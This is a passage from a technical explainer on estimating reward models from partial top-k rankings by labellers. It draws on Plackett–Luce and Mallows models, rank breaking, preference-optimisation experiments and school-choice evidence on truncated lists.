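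Their alternative gives up a little protection in return for a much better model. It estimates each labeller's rewards separately and then takes the median, which limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose five labellers give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the last changes their answer to 30. The mean rises from 3 to 8, but the median stays at 3. That labeller could move the median only by reporting a weight below 3, which would move it further from the 5 they want. Some incentive to misreport remains because the method must estimate the weights from noisy labels, but the bound on that incentive roughly halves when each labeller supplies four times as many labels. The guarantee requires the model to be able to adjust each feature independently of the others, which may be unrealistic because, for instance, more detailed answers are usually longer too.

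Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside how to estimate preferences and ask which ways of combining them are strategyproof. One is to hold a separate vote on each choice the model will face, counting only which option each person prefers. Another is to pick one person at random and follow their preferences. Exaggerating doesn't help anyone under either rule, but neither rule properly accounts for how strongly people feel. If three people prefer one answer by 1 point each, and two prefer the other by 5 points each, a majority vote chooses the first answer, although the second would give 7 more points in total.

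These results show what labellers could gain by misreporting, but not how many try. The motive to misreport is probably weak for a contractor who is one of dozens, works on unrelated prompts and never uses the finished model. It is stronger for a volunteer on a project with few contributors, or for an arena visitor who wants a particular company's model to win. Developers who rely on such people have another reason not to count omissions as losses.

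### When the assumption is easiest and hardest to believe

The assumption is easiest to believe when a labeller sees three or four short answers to a factual question and must pick the best. The labeller's list then has only one response, so there is no order within it to get wrong. The form fixes the list's length, so the length cannot depend on the labeller's preferences. The assumption then requires only that the chosen response is better than the others, which is what the developer asked the labeller to judge. This will usually be true if the labeller reads every answer and has no reason to misreport.

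Ghafouri and colleagues name three conditions under which labels are reasonable measures of preference: labellers share an understanding of what they are judging, they hold stable views about it, and the form records those views without distortion. They suggest that tasks with clear differences in quality are especially likely to meet these conditions.

At the other extreme, a labeller who is timed and paid by the task is shown nine long replies to a question about a moral dispute and asked to rank as many as they like. They may settle on an order only as they write it down, and a different wording of the question might have led to a different order. They may stop because time is short or because the next reply is long. The instruction to prefer "helpful" replies is also ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally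 supportive and a third practical. One labeller may therefore omit a warm reply that another would rank first, although both followed the instructions.

Unreliable labels of this kind can change a developer's conclusions. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators gave ratings, not partial rankings, so the figure doesn't measure how often unranked responses are really worse. But if people are this inconsistent about content they rated, a developer should not treat leaving a reply unranked as a firm judgment. For the labeller with nine long replies, the safest reading of "b, then a" is that b seemed better than a at the time.

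## Estimating rewards when unranked responses are taken to be worse

A developer who accepts weak truth-telling reads "b, then a" as a top-2 list, with c and d worse than both. The two main ways to estimate rewards from this list are to compute the probability of the whole list or to split it into pairs. Both methods must include the unranked responses, because leaving them out shrinks the estimated differences between the ranked ones.

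### The probability of a top-k list

A response's weight is the exponential of its reward. Suppose b has a weight of 4, a has 3, c has 2 and d has 1. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the chance that the labeller picks a response next is its weight divided by the total weight of the responses still available. The labeller picks b first with probability 4/10, then picks a from the remaining three with probability 3/6. The list "b, then a" therefore has a probability of 4/10 × 3/6 = 0.2.

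Adding up the probabilities of the full rankings that agree with the list gives the same answer. There are two: "b, a, c, d", with probability 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.133, and "b, a, d, c", with probability 4/10 × 3/6 × 1/3 = 0.067. Their sum is 0.2. Either c or d must come third, so the factors for the places after the list always add up to one and don't affect the total. But c and d remain in the denominators of the earlier factors, because the labeller could have picked either of them instead.

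For a list y₁, …, yₖ, the general formula is

P(list) = product over i = 1, …, k of exp(r(yᵢ)) / [sum of exp(r(y)) over every shown response y not ranked before yᵢ]

Economists call the same formula the rank-ordered or exploded logit, and use it to estimate families' preferences for schools. When k = 1, it gives the probability of a single best choice. When the list includes all but one of the responses, it gives the probability of a full ranking, because the remaining response must come last.

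*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) uses a related identity to recover the probabilities of longer lists from simpler data. Response a is the best of a, c and d if it comes first overall, with probability 0.3, or if b comes first and a second, with probability 0.2. These add up to 0.5, which is also a's share of the weight when b is not on offer (3/6). A developer who knew how often labellers choose a from all four responses, and how often they choose it from a, c and d, could therefore subtract the first from the second to find how often they would return "b, then a", without asking anyone for a list.

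To train a reward model, developers take the negative logarithm of the formula and search for the rewards that make it as small as possible:

loss = sum over i = 1, …, k of { log [sum of exp(r(y)) over every shown response y not ranked before yᵢ] − r(yᵢ) }

The reward model has to score every response shown, including the unranked ones. For "b, then a", the loss is 0.92 for the first pick plus 0.69 for the second, or 1.61.

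The slope of the loss determines how strongly each list pushes each reward up or down. At each pick, the chosen response gets an upward push of one minus its probability, and each response passed over gets a downward push equal to its probability. Over the two picks, b's net push is +0.60, a's is +0.20, c's is −0.53 and d's is −0.27. The push on c is twice the push on d because c has twice the weight. Tang and Feng apply this formula to language models and also find that the higher an unchosen response's current reward, the more training lowers it. This is sensible if the labeller read c and rejected it. If the labeller never read c, the list lowers c's reward without evidence, and the push is stronger the higher that reward currently is.

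In school choice, the same school appears on thousands of families' lists, so economists can estimate its appeal directly. But a response usually appears in only one shown set, and few labellers may ever see it, so a reward model can only average out noise across different responses that share features, such as a clear structure or a factual error.

### Breaking a list into pairs

Many training programs accept only pairs. Rank breaking turns "b, then a" into five pairs: b over a, b over c, b over d, a over c and a over d. The developer then multiplies their Bradley–Terry probabilities, which gives 4/7 × 4/6 × 4/5 × 3/5 × 3/4 = 0.14. The probability of the list is 0.2. The product is lower because it treats the pairs as five separate judgments that could have contradicted one another. The rewards that maximise this product may still be the right ones.

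Statisticians call a method consistent if its estimates approach the truth as data accumulate. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) works out which choices of pairs give consistent estimates under the Plackett–Luce model. Among the comparisons the developer keeps, the odds of one response beating another must equal the ratio of the two responses' weights. In the example, b must beat d four times for every time it loses to d. The table shows the results of using several rules for choosing which pairs to keep in the example.

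| Pairs kept from each ranking of four responses | Odds that b beats d in the kept pairs |
|---|---|
| All six pairs | 4 to 1 |
| The five pairs that include a top-2 response | 4 to 1 |
| Only the pair in the last two places | 4 to 1 |
| Only neighbours (first and second, second and third, third and fourth) | 2.3 to 1 |
| Only the best and the worst | 11.3 to 1 |
| Only the pair in the top two places | 1.5 to 1 |

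Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that the first three rules are consistent for any weights, and that comparing only neighbours is inconsistent unless all the weights are equal. Neighbours look closer in quality than they are, because two responses land next to each other more often when the labeller happens to perceive them as similar. A developer who kept only the top and bottom responses from people's rankings would instead exaggerate the differences in reward, because two responses reach opposite ends of a ranking mostly when the labeller perceives a wide gap between them.

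*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) turns the condition into a practical rule. A developer who compares a response with any response ranked below it must compare it with all the responses below it and weight those comparisons equally. The five pairs from "b, then a" follow this rule because they compare b with all three responses below it and a with both responses below it.

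The rule can exclude comparisons that the labeller made. Suppose a form asks for the best and the worst of four responses, and the labeller names b and d. This also implies five comparisons, but only b's three pass the rule. The labeller prefers a and c to d, but the answer doesn't show whether a beats c, so neither is compared with everything below it. If the developer uses all five comparisons, the estimated odds of b beating d will be 4.6 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The exact method adds up the probabilities of both orders that fit the answer, which is easy for four responses. It becomes impractical when many orders fit. For example, if people report only which item they would rank tenth, the nine items above it have 362,880 possible orders. Rank breaking greatly reduces the computation in such cases, but Khetan and Oh point out that it saves no computation for top-k lists, because the exact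 formula is already short.

They also show how to weight the pairs for the greatest accuracy. Each comparison gets a weight of 1/(K − p), where K is the number of responses shown and p is the place of the higher-ranked one. If a labeller ranks "b, then a" from four responses, b's three comparisons count a third each and a's two count a half each, so both picks have the same total weight. In simulations with 1,024 items, shown 128 at a time, these weights were as accurate as the exact formula and more accurate than equal weights. The gain is slight with small sets. For example, if four responses are equally good, equal weights need only about 2% more top-2 lists than the exact formula to reach the same precision.

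In the same simulations, top-k lists led to much larger errors for the least-preferred items under all of these methods, because those items rarely made it onto a list. When people instead reported items from places spread throughout the ranking, the errors were about equal for all items. A reward model that learns from short top-k lists will therefore be better at recognising good responses than at telling a poor one from a terrible one.

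Khetan and Oh fix the form of each person's answer in advance, so their guarantees do not cover labellers who decide how many responses to rank. The guarantees also require the Plackett–Luce model to hold. Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested their methods on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which the model fits poorly, and warned that breaking rankings into pairs might give a different answer from maximum likelihood when the model fits poorly.

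### How much the pairs are worth

Breaking a list into pairs increases the number of comparisons without adding evidence. If a labeller perceives b unusually favourably on one occasion, b wins three comparisons because of that single perception, so a developer who treats them as independent will be too confident in the result.

Zhu and colleagues give the correct variance for pairs that come from full rankings, which accounts for the correlation between comparisons within a ranking. When all K responses are equally good and each has its own reward, the true variance is (K + 1)/3 times what independent pairs would give. The six pairs from a ranking of four responses therefore carry as much information as 3.6 independent comparisons, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine carry as much as 10.8. With nine responses, a developer who ignored this correlation would report margins of error about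 half as wide as they should be.

This matters once the rewards are used to train a language model. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 on average, however much data the developer collects. They propose a pessimistic method that lowers each estimate by an amount that depends on its uncertainty. A developer who mistook 36 overlapping pairs for 36 independent ones would not lower the estimates enough.

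Fitting full rankings directly uses the data somewhat more efficiently than splitting them into pairs. In the simple case above, splitting requires about 6% more rankings with four responses and 14% more with nine. With limited data, Zhu and colleagues' error bound is worse for the full-ranking method, but they think this reflects a loose proof rather than a real disadvantage.

An advantage of this size is hard to see in practice. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had the AI model GPT-5.6 Luna rank images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing a task. They trained some reward models on the full rankings and others on all the implied pairs. With four images per ranking, the robot learned to open a drawer in 86% of attempts with full rankings and 84% with pairs. The widest gap was for pressing a button with five images per ranking, at 26%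 with full rankings and 7% with pairs. None of the nine differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They ran each condition only five times, and results varied too much between runs to detect a difference of a few percentage points. They also cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which pairs did better in practice, despite the theory.

Most developers can therefore choose between the full formula and a consistent set of pairs mainly on convenience, but whether they keep the unranked responses matters far more.

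### Discarding the unranked responses

A cautious developer might train only on the stated comparison, b over a, and discard c and d. If the list is a top-2 list, this distorts even the stated comparison, because weak responses reach the top two mostly when the labeller perceives them unusually favourably.

In the example, the labeller returns "b, then a" with probability 4/10 × 3/6 = 0.200 and "a, then b" with probability 3/10 × 4/7 = 0.171. Among lists that contain both, b therefore beats a at odds of 7 to 6, whereas the ratio of their weights is 4 to 3. The distortion is worse for the weaker responses. Although c's weight is twice d's, c beats d at odds of only 9 to 8 among lists that contain both.

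If the total weight of the shown set is W, the odds that response i beats response j within a top-2 list are

(W − weight of j) / (W − weight of i)

For b and a, this is (10 − 3)/(10 − 4) = 7/6. As labellers are shown more responses, the odds approach 1 to 1. With five more responses of weight 2 each, b would beat even d at odds of only 19 to 16. Developers who show labellers many responses and keep only the pairs within short ranked lists will therefore infer that all the responses are nearly equal.

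A developer could not detect the distortion by checking how well the model fits. The distorted odds are exactly those of a Bradley–Terry model with weights of 1/6 for b, 1/7 for a, 1/8 for c and 1/9 for d, so the reward model would perfectly predict other pairs from the same kind of list. It would also put the four responses in the right order. But the gaps between their rewards would be wrong, and those gaps determine how strongly the language model comes to favour one response over another. Multiplying every reward by the same number would not correct them, because the gap between b and a shrinks by about half and the gap between c and d by more than four-fifths.

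Discarding the unranked responses is right when chance decided which responses the labeller ranked. Suppose the software picks two of the four at random and the labeller ranks those two. Then b beats a at 4 to 3 and c beats d at 2 to 1, matching their weights. Treating this ranking as a top-2 list would be a mistake. Each response appears in half of the lists however good it is, so the top-k formula would give them all similar weights. With unlimited data, it would estimate b's weight at only 1.16 times d's, when the true ratio is 4. Discarding the unranked responses from a true top-2 list also underestimates this ratio, at 1.5, so neither method is safe when a developer does not know how the list arose.

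### Filling in the missing ranks

The Mallows model offers another way to handle partial rankings. It starts from a single consensus ranking instead of rewards, and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from the consensus. One common measure of distance is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, make the probability of a ranking at distance D from the consensus proportional to

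exp(−αD/n)

where n is the number of items and α sets how closely people follow the consensus. With four responses and α = 4, each reversed pair makes a ranking about 2.7 times less likely.

Their method fills in each person's missing ranks at random, keeping to what the person said and favouring rankings close to the current consensus. It then updates the consensus using the completed rankings, and repeats both steps many times. The variation between rounds measures the uncertainty, so a developer can estimate, for example, the probability that a response belongs in the top two.

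Weak truth-telling determines which full rankings the method may use to complete a partial one. If "b, then a" is a top-2 list, only "b, a, c, d" and "b, a, d, c" are possible. With α = 4 and a current consensus of "b, a, c, d", the method will pick the first about 73% of the time. If the list is a subset ranking, any of the 12 orders with b above a is possible. The developer has to decide beforehand which kind of list it is, and the simulation will run without errors even if that decision is wrong.

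Vitelli and colleagues also studied items that nobody ranked. When people give top-k lists, these items come below every item that someone ranked in the most probable consensus. Leaving them out from the start doesn't change the order of the others, and it saves a lot of computing time with a catalogue of thousands of films. In labelling, the risk is that a response too far down the page for anyone to read will be placed last even if it is good.

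On its own, the Mallows model only orders a fixed set of items and cannot score a new response. Developers could use it to merge several labellers' rankings of the same set of responses. To train a language model with it, they would also need a way to link a response's rank to its text.

### Training a language model directly on top-k lists

Tang and Feng supply such a link in Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO). Their method extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the ideal solution given earlier to find the reward implied by a change in a response's probability:

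r(y) = (1/β) × log(new probability of y / old probability of y) + constant

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in all comparisons. Ordinary DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, while RCPO puts it into the probability of a best-of-set choice or a top-k list.

Tang and Feng try two models of how labellers choose. One is the top-k formula above, which they call the multinomial logit model. The other is a version of the Mallows model with a different measure of distance. In this model only the order of the responses matters, and a number φ between 0 and 1 sets how noisy the choices are. With four responses and φ = 0.5, the labeller picks the best one 53% of the time, the second-best 27%, the third 13% and the worst 7%, whether the responses are nearly equal or far apart.

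The two models use the unranked responses differently. For "b, then a", the logit version compares b with a, c and d together, and then a with c and d. The Mallows version compares b with a, using a weight of 3, and compares a with c and with d, using a weight of 1 for each. It doesn't compare b directly with c or d.

The pairwise and Mallows losses also differ when a comparison contradicts the model's rewards. Suppose the labeller never read d, and the language model rightly gives d an implied reward 3 higher than a's. With β = 1, the false comparison "a over d" gives the usual pairwise loss a gradient of size 0.95 with respect to the reward difference, close to its maximum of 1. The Mallows loss has a gradient of size 0.045, against a maximum of 0.25, because its gradient is largest when the rewards are close. A false inference about an unread response therefore does less harm under the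 Mallows loss, provided that the model already rates the response highly. However, the Mallows loss is equally slow to correct a model that is badly wrong.

The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, not people, ranked the responses in the experiments. Tang and Feng generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, had the model score and rank them, and kept only the top one, two, three or four in each ranking. The shortened lists satisfy weak truth-telling by construction, because the model scored every response, the omitted ones all scored lower, and the researchers fixed the length. The experiments therefore measure how useful top-k lists are when the assumption holds, not how often it holds for people.

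The table gives the main results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. In AlpacaEval 2, the trained model and GPT-4-Turbo answer the same 805 questions. In Arena-Hard, the trained model and an older GPT-4 answer the same 500 technical prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judges which answer is better, and the figures are the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. The length-controlled figure adjusts for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts the implied reward for response length.

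| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| DPO, best against worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top 2 | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 |
| SimPO | 44.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 |
| Logit, best of five | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 |
| Logit, top 2 of five | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Mallows, best against worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
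| Mallows, best of five | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| Mallows, top 2 of five | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |

The Mallows version with top-2 lists has the best unadjusted scores, 13 points above DPO on AlpacaEval 2. With length controlled, its lead over DPO is less than one point and SimPO beats both, which suggests that much of the gain came from longer answers. The choice between Mallows and logit also seems to matter more than the extra rank. Mallows training on simple pairs beats both logit versions on the unadjusted measures, and adding a second rank had no clear effect on the logit version.

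The lead also depends on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard instead, the top-2 Mallows version won 25.8% of comparisons, behind DPO at 25.9% and SimPO at 27.2%. On a second base model, Gemma-2-9B-it, the Mallows version stayed slightly ahead under the new judge, with 51.0% against DPO's 49.4%, but the margins of error overlap. On a third model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, it led on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to SimPO on Arena-Hard.

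The poor result for DPO on all implied pairs is harder to explain. A top-2 list of five responses gives seven pairs, and this set satisfies Khetan and Oh's rule. Yet training on it took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 for the top-2 methods, and gave lower scores than training on a single pair per prompt. The theory may not apply here, because it covers unlimited data with Plackett–Luce noise, whereas the researchers trained a large neural network on rankings that came from fixed scores. Developers who break lists into pairs should therefore test the result against the full top-k loss, even when their choice of pairs is consistent in theory.

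Top-k lists made good use of limited data. The top-2 Mallows version, trained on about 40% of the prompts, roughly matched DPO trained on all of them. Longer lists brought little further gain. On AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted scores for lists of one, two, three and four places were 51.2, 53.0, 52.6 and 51.1, with a standard error of about 1.7 points each. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to rank reliably, and that asking for them may burden annotators. This is plausible for people, but testing it would require lists made by people.

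## Checking the effect of list-length limits

A labeller may rank only two responses because the form has only two places, or because they chose to stop there. A list-length limit, or cap, binds when the labeller would have ranked another response if the form had allowed it. An unfilled place shows that the cap didn't bind, but a full list doesn't prove that it did, since a labeller with three places may have wanted to rank exactly three.

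Weak truth-telling can fail in different ways depending on whether a cap limits the list or people choose its length. When a cap binds, people may use their limited places on something other than their favourites. When people choose the length themselves, they have room for all their favourites, but their decision to stop may depend on what they think of the responses.

### Applicants who skip a favourite

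Caps on list length are common in school and college admissions. Students in Paris can list up to eight schools, although their district usually offers between 10 and 17. Under deferred acceptance, a student rejected by every school on their list gets no place, so a cap gives students a reason to leave out schools that are likely to reject them. Che and colleagues describe a student who prefers schools a, b, c and d in that order, may list only three, and submits "a, c, d" because b is likely to reject them.

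An invented example shows how this can benefit the student. Suppose the student values schools a, b, c and d at 10, 9, 6 and 4, and having no place at 0. The chances of admission are 30% at a, 5% at b, 50% at c and 100% at d, each independent of the others. The honest list "a, b, c" has an expected value of 5.3 and leaves a 33% risk of no place. The list "a, c, d" has an expected value of 6.5 and guarantees a place. Assuming weak truth-telling, we would then wrongly infer that the student prefers both c and d to b, although the order within the list still matches the student's preferences.

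Che and colleagues report that participants in laboratory experiments on deferred acceptance also comply with weak truth-telling less often when the experimenters cap the length of their lists.

### Why a cap matters less to labellers

Labellers don't face this problem because responses can't reject them, so a cap on list length alone gives an honest labeller no reason to leave out a favourite.

A cap could still lead labellers to leave out better responses in favour of worse ones if they also have another motive, such as a wish for variety. Suppose nine responses suggest birthday presents, the form has three places, and the three best responses all recommend the same book. A labeller who thinks of the list as a selection for the user may include one of the three and fill the other two places with mediocre responses that suggest different presents. Under weak truth-telling, the developer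 would then infer that the two omitted book responses are worse than the mediocre ones. The labeller has honestly answered a question about sets of responses, but the developer wanted to know about each response separately.

The other motive is to influence training. As the example of strategic labellers showed, a labeller can harm a close rival to their favourite by leaving it out. This omission stands out if the developer expects complete rankings, but nobody would notice it if labellers could list only three of nine responses, because every list would omit at least six. Both motives are probably rare among contractors who rank short answers to unrelated prompts, and instructions to judge each response on its own should reduce the first motive.

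### What short lists cost

Even if every labeller is honest, a cap on list length loses information. Migali and colleagues work out how many lists a learner needs to rank n items correctly under the Plackett–Luce model. Compared with full rankings, it needs about n/h times as many top-h lists, or about n times as many single best choices. With nine responses, that is about three times as many top-3 lists or nine times as many single choices. The same factors apply if the learner only has to identify the best item. Apart from logarithmic terms, no method can do better in the worst case.

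These rates describe how the effect of a length limit grows, not its exact size, and they overstate the effect for small sets. If all the responses are equally good, a direct calculation of how precisely the lists determine the rewards gives the multiples in the table.

| Responses shown | Responses ranked | Lists needed, relative to full rankings | Estimate from n/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.6 | 4 |
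| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 6.9 | 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |

A labeller who ranks two of four responses supplies almost three quarters of the information in a full ranking. But the shorter list saves only the effort of ordering the other two. The labeller still has to read all four, because otherwise the developer cannot treat the unranked responses as worse.

The number of lists needed also depends on how close the items are in quality. In Migali and colleagues' formulas, it grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap between the weights of neighbouring items, so halving that gap quadruples the number. If two responses are nearly equal, a developer may do better to leave their order uncertain than to collect enough lists to settle it.

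Extra lists also don't help if the analyst misunderstands why comparisons are missing. In one of Migali and colleagues' simulations, each person ordered only their top three and bottom three of 15 items. Three standard methods, including one that counts how often each item wins its comparisons, failed to recover the true order. An item ranked third from last won both of its recorded comparisons, as the top item did, so counting wins made weak items look strong. The researchers' own method, which finds the item in each pair that wins more often when people compare the two and then links the results into a chain, did recover the true order.

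### Unfilled lists are not proof of truthfulness

Even if hardly anyone uses every slot on the form, the cap may still do harm and the lists may not be truthful. Surveys in three countries found many students who had room for their favourite but didn't put it first.

The most detailed evidence comes from Chile, where college applicants could list up to ten programmes until the limit rose to 20 in 2023. For *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026) worked with the education ministry to survey applicants after the deadline but before the results. Students knew their scores and what they had submitted, but not where they had got in. In 2020, they were asked for their true favourite programme. Among the 10,390 students who had not filled their lists, 31% had left their favourite out and another 9% had ranked it below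 something else.

Some students misunderstand survey questions of this kind. For example, some said they had skipped their favourite because of its cost, which suggests it wasn't their favourite once they had considered everything. Larroucau and colleagues dropped students who gave such reasons, so their estimates are conservative. Che and colleagues cite an earlier Chilean survey in which only 43% of applicants said they had ranked their true first choice, although 90% had unused places on their lists.

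Most of the omissions were harmless, because only 8% of the students who left out their favourite programme had any real chance of getting into it. Students who underestimated their chances were more likely to make a harmful omission. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025), a paper on matching markets, also cites the Chilean research as evidence that applicants omit programmes they are unlikely to enter even when the cap gives them no reason to.

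A second Chilean survey, in 2022, tested whether students list every programme they would accept. Among 7,311 students whose lists still had room, 28% had left out a programme they would prefer to having no place. Leaving out a programme therefore did not necessarily mean that a student found it unacceptable.

Students in Mexico City submit up to 20 high school choices before taking the exam that decides their priority. In *Self-Selection in School Choice*, Chen and Pereyra (2016) studied 134,706 applicants who said in a questionnaire that they wanted to attend UNAM, the national university. UNAM runs its own high schools and gives their students priority for university places, so Chen and Pereyra assumed that these applicants liked one of those schools best. Yet 22% put a different school first. Of that group, only 2.5% had used all 20 choices, and about 23% later scored high enough to enter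 a UNAM high school.

The Mexican study infers each student's favourite high school from a question about universities, which is weaker evidence than a question about high schools would be. Students who didn't put a UNAM school first lived 14 km from the nearest one on average, compared with 9 km for those who did. Some may have wanted the university but truly preferred a high school closer to home. Others may have been following the official guidance, which told applicants to be "very conscious and objective" about how well they were likely to do in the exam.

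Danish applicants can list up to eight programmes, but only 2% list all eight. Che and colleagues report that 20% of surveyed applicants would have changed their list if they could have been admitted anywhere, and that 60% of these, or about 12% of everyone surveyed, had left out their favourite. In *Why Do Students Lie and Should We Worry?*, Chrisander and Bjerre-Nielsen asked the applicants about the admission process and their personalities, and found that pessimism about admission explained most omissions.

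These percentages don't apply to labellers, because fear of rejection was the main cause. But the same inference is faulty in both settings. An unfilled list shows that the form had room for another response, but a developer still needs to know why the labeller didn't add one.

### Labellers who list every response above a standard

Chilean high schools provide an example of chosen length without any cap. The application is free and has no limit, yet about 60% of parents list three schools at most. Nath (2020), in *Preference Estimation in Deferred Acceptance with Partial School Rankings*, explains this with a threshold. Each child has a fallback school, and parents list another school only if

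value of the school − c/p > value of the fallback

where c is the burden of listing a school and p is the chance of admission. With a burden of 0.1, a school must be 0.2 better than the fallback if the chance is 50%, but 10 better if the chance is 1%.

Labelling involves no admission decision, so p is effectively 1, and the rule simplifies to listing every response that seems better than a fixed standard. A labeller who has read everything and wants to name the good responses could plausibly follow this rule. List length then depends on preferences, but the estimated rewards need not be biased if the developer uses lists of every length. An example with two responses shows why.

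Suppose a labeller sees two responses, b with a reward of 1 and a with a reward of 0, and lists those with a perceived utility above 0. Under Gumbel noise, the possible answers have these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| b only | 34.4% |
| a only | 4.2% |
| b, then a | 37.0% |
| a, then b | 22.1% |
| Neither | 2.4% |

Among one-item lists, b comes first 8.2 times as often as a, but among two-item lists, only 1.7 times as often. Neither figure matches the true ratio of their weights, which is 2.7 to 1. Pooling all the non-empty lists recovers that ratio, with b first in 71.3% of them and a first in 26.2%. A developer who kept only unfilled lists, hoping they were more truthful, would greatly exaggerate b's lead.

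Pooling works because of a property of Gumbel noise that is easier to see if we turn utilities into arrival times. Suppose a response with perceived utility U arrives at time exp(−U). Better responses then arrive earlier, so the labeller ranks responses in order of arrival. The labeller's standard becomes a deadline, and the labeller lists every response that arrives before it. A standard of 0 gives a deadline of exp(0) = 1.

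Under Gumbel noise, each arrival time has an exponential distribution whose rate is the response's weight, so a response's chance of arriving in the next instant doesn't depend on how long it has already taken. At any moment before either has arrived, b is therefore 2.7 times as likely as a to arrive next. The deadline affects how many responses arrive, but not these odds.

The argument extends to longer lists. Once b has arrived, each remaining response takes second place with probability proportional to its weight, and the same holds for every later place. These probabilities are the factors in the top-k formula from the previous section. The developer uses one factor for each place the labeller filled and none for the places after the deadline. The argument also covers a labeller who stops when the next response falls a set distance below the last one listed, because the deadline then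 depends only on responses that have already arrived.

One-item lists are misleading because whether a list has only one item depends on what happened after the first arrival. "b only" occurs when a misses the deadline, which is common, while "a only" requires b to miss it, which is rare. Separating lists by length therefore brings back the bias that pooling avoids.

The top-k formula leaves out the evidence in a list's length. The number of responses that arrive in time depends on their weights, so length shows how good the responses are compared with the labeller's standard. In the example, 93% of lists include b and 63% include a. Comparisons alone can't show how the responses measure up to that standard, because they determine rewards only up to an added constant. Leaving out length makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them.

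The result depends on labellers sharing the same rewards, or at least on their standards being unrelated to their tastes. Suppose almost everyone ranks response a first. Half the labellers mostly prefer b to c, but have strict standards and list only a. The other half mostly prefer c to b, and are lenient and list a second response too. Since only the lenient half list a second choice, the developer will conclude that c is clearly better than b, although labellers as a whole are evenly divided.

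The result can also fail under other kinds of noise. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the rewards are again 1 and 0, and the standard is 1. If labellers always had to name a favourite, they would choose b by 3.2 to 1. If they may return an empty list, b comes first in the non-empty lists by 4.4 to 1. This is because the worse response needs an unusually large error to reach the standard, and large errors are rarer under normal noise than under Gumbel noise. Requiring at least one response would remove the bias from first choices in this example, but later places could still be biased.

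### Estimating length and order together

A developer can model the decision to stop ranking instead of relying on pooling. Awadelkarim and Ugander (2024), in *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders*, compare two ways to do this. A composite model draws a length, then draws a ranking and cuts it to that length. An augmented model adds an END token to the options, and at each step the person picks either another item or END, which finishes the list.

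The augmented model only slightly changes the Plackett–Luce calculation. Take the earlier weights of 4 for b, 3 for a, 2 for c and 1 for d, and give END a weight of 2. The probability of "b, then a" followed by END is

4/12 × 3/8 × 2/5 = 0.05

The chance of stopping rises as the list grows, because fewer good responses are left to pick instead of END. It is 17% before the first pick, 25% once the labeller has picked b, and 40% once they have picked both b and a. In terms of arrival times, END is a deadline that the labeller draws anew for each list.

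Awadelkarim and Ugander test six models on seven datasets from San Francisco. Five datasets come from elections in 2018 and 2019, each with three to eight candidates and between about 24,000 and 254,000 ballots. Voters ranked two or three candidates on average. The other two datasets contain kindergarten applications from about 3,500 families a year, who ranked nine or ten of 152 programmes on average. The researchers fitted each model to four fifths of the lists, measured how well it predicted the rest, and then used it to simulate new lists.

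| Model | Main results |
|---|---|
| Composite, with length unrelated to order | Realistic lengths, but too few simulated families got their top choices |
| Composite, with length and order predicted from family characteristics | Second-worst predictions, on school data only |
| Composite, with separate rewards for each list length | Realistic lengths, and school assignments close to the real ones |
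| END with one fixed reward | Worst predictions, and shorter simulated lists than the other models |
| END with a different reward at each position | Lengths at least as realistic as those of the composite models, but too few simulated families got their top choices |
| All rewards different at each position | Best predictions for elections and most accurate first choices, but simulated lists that were too long |

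No model was best at everything, and on the school data four of the six predicted unseen lists about equally well. The clearest result is that a single fixed END reward failed, which suggests that people's readiness to stop changes as they move down a list in ways that the remaining options don't explain. The model that used family characteristics did poorly because it assumed that list lengths follow a Poisson distribution, which didn't fit the data.

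A model that predicts lists better won't necessarily give the right rewards. Someone simulating an election or a school system wants realistic lists, but a developer training a reward model needs accurate rewards. In the two-response example, fitting separate rewards for each list length would give a reward gap between b and a of 2.1 in one-item lists and 0.5 in two-item lists. This model would predict the lists very well, but the true gap is 1 for everyone. Applying the ordinary top-k formula to all the lists together would give the correct gap.

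The composite model that treats length as unrelated to order makes the same assumption as weak truth-telling. It gives the same reward estimates as the top-k formula, so modelling length lets a developer simulate lists but doesn't correct any bias. An END token with a different reward at each position is more useful for labelling, because it can represent labellers who become more likely to stop as they tire. But Awadelkarim and Ugander's models work with a fixed set of items, so they can't predict how people would rank a new one. A developer would have to let the reward model score each response from its text and estimate only the END rewards separately.

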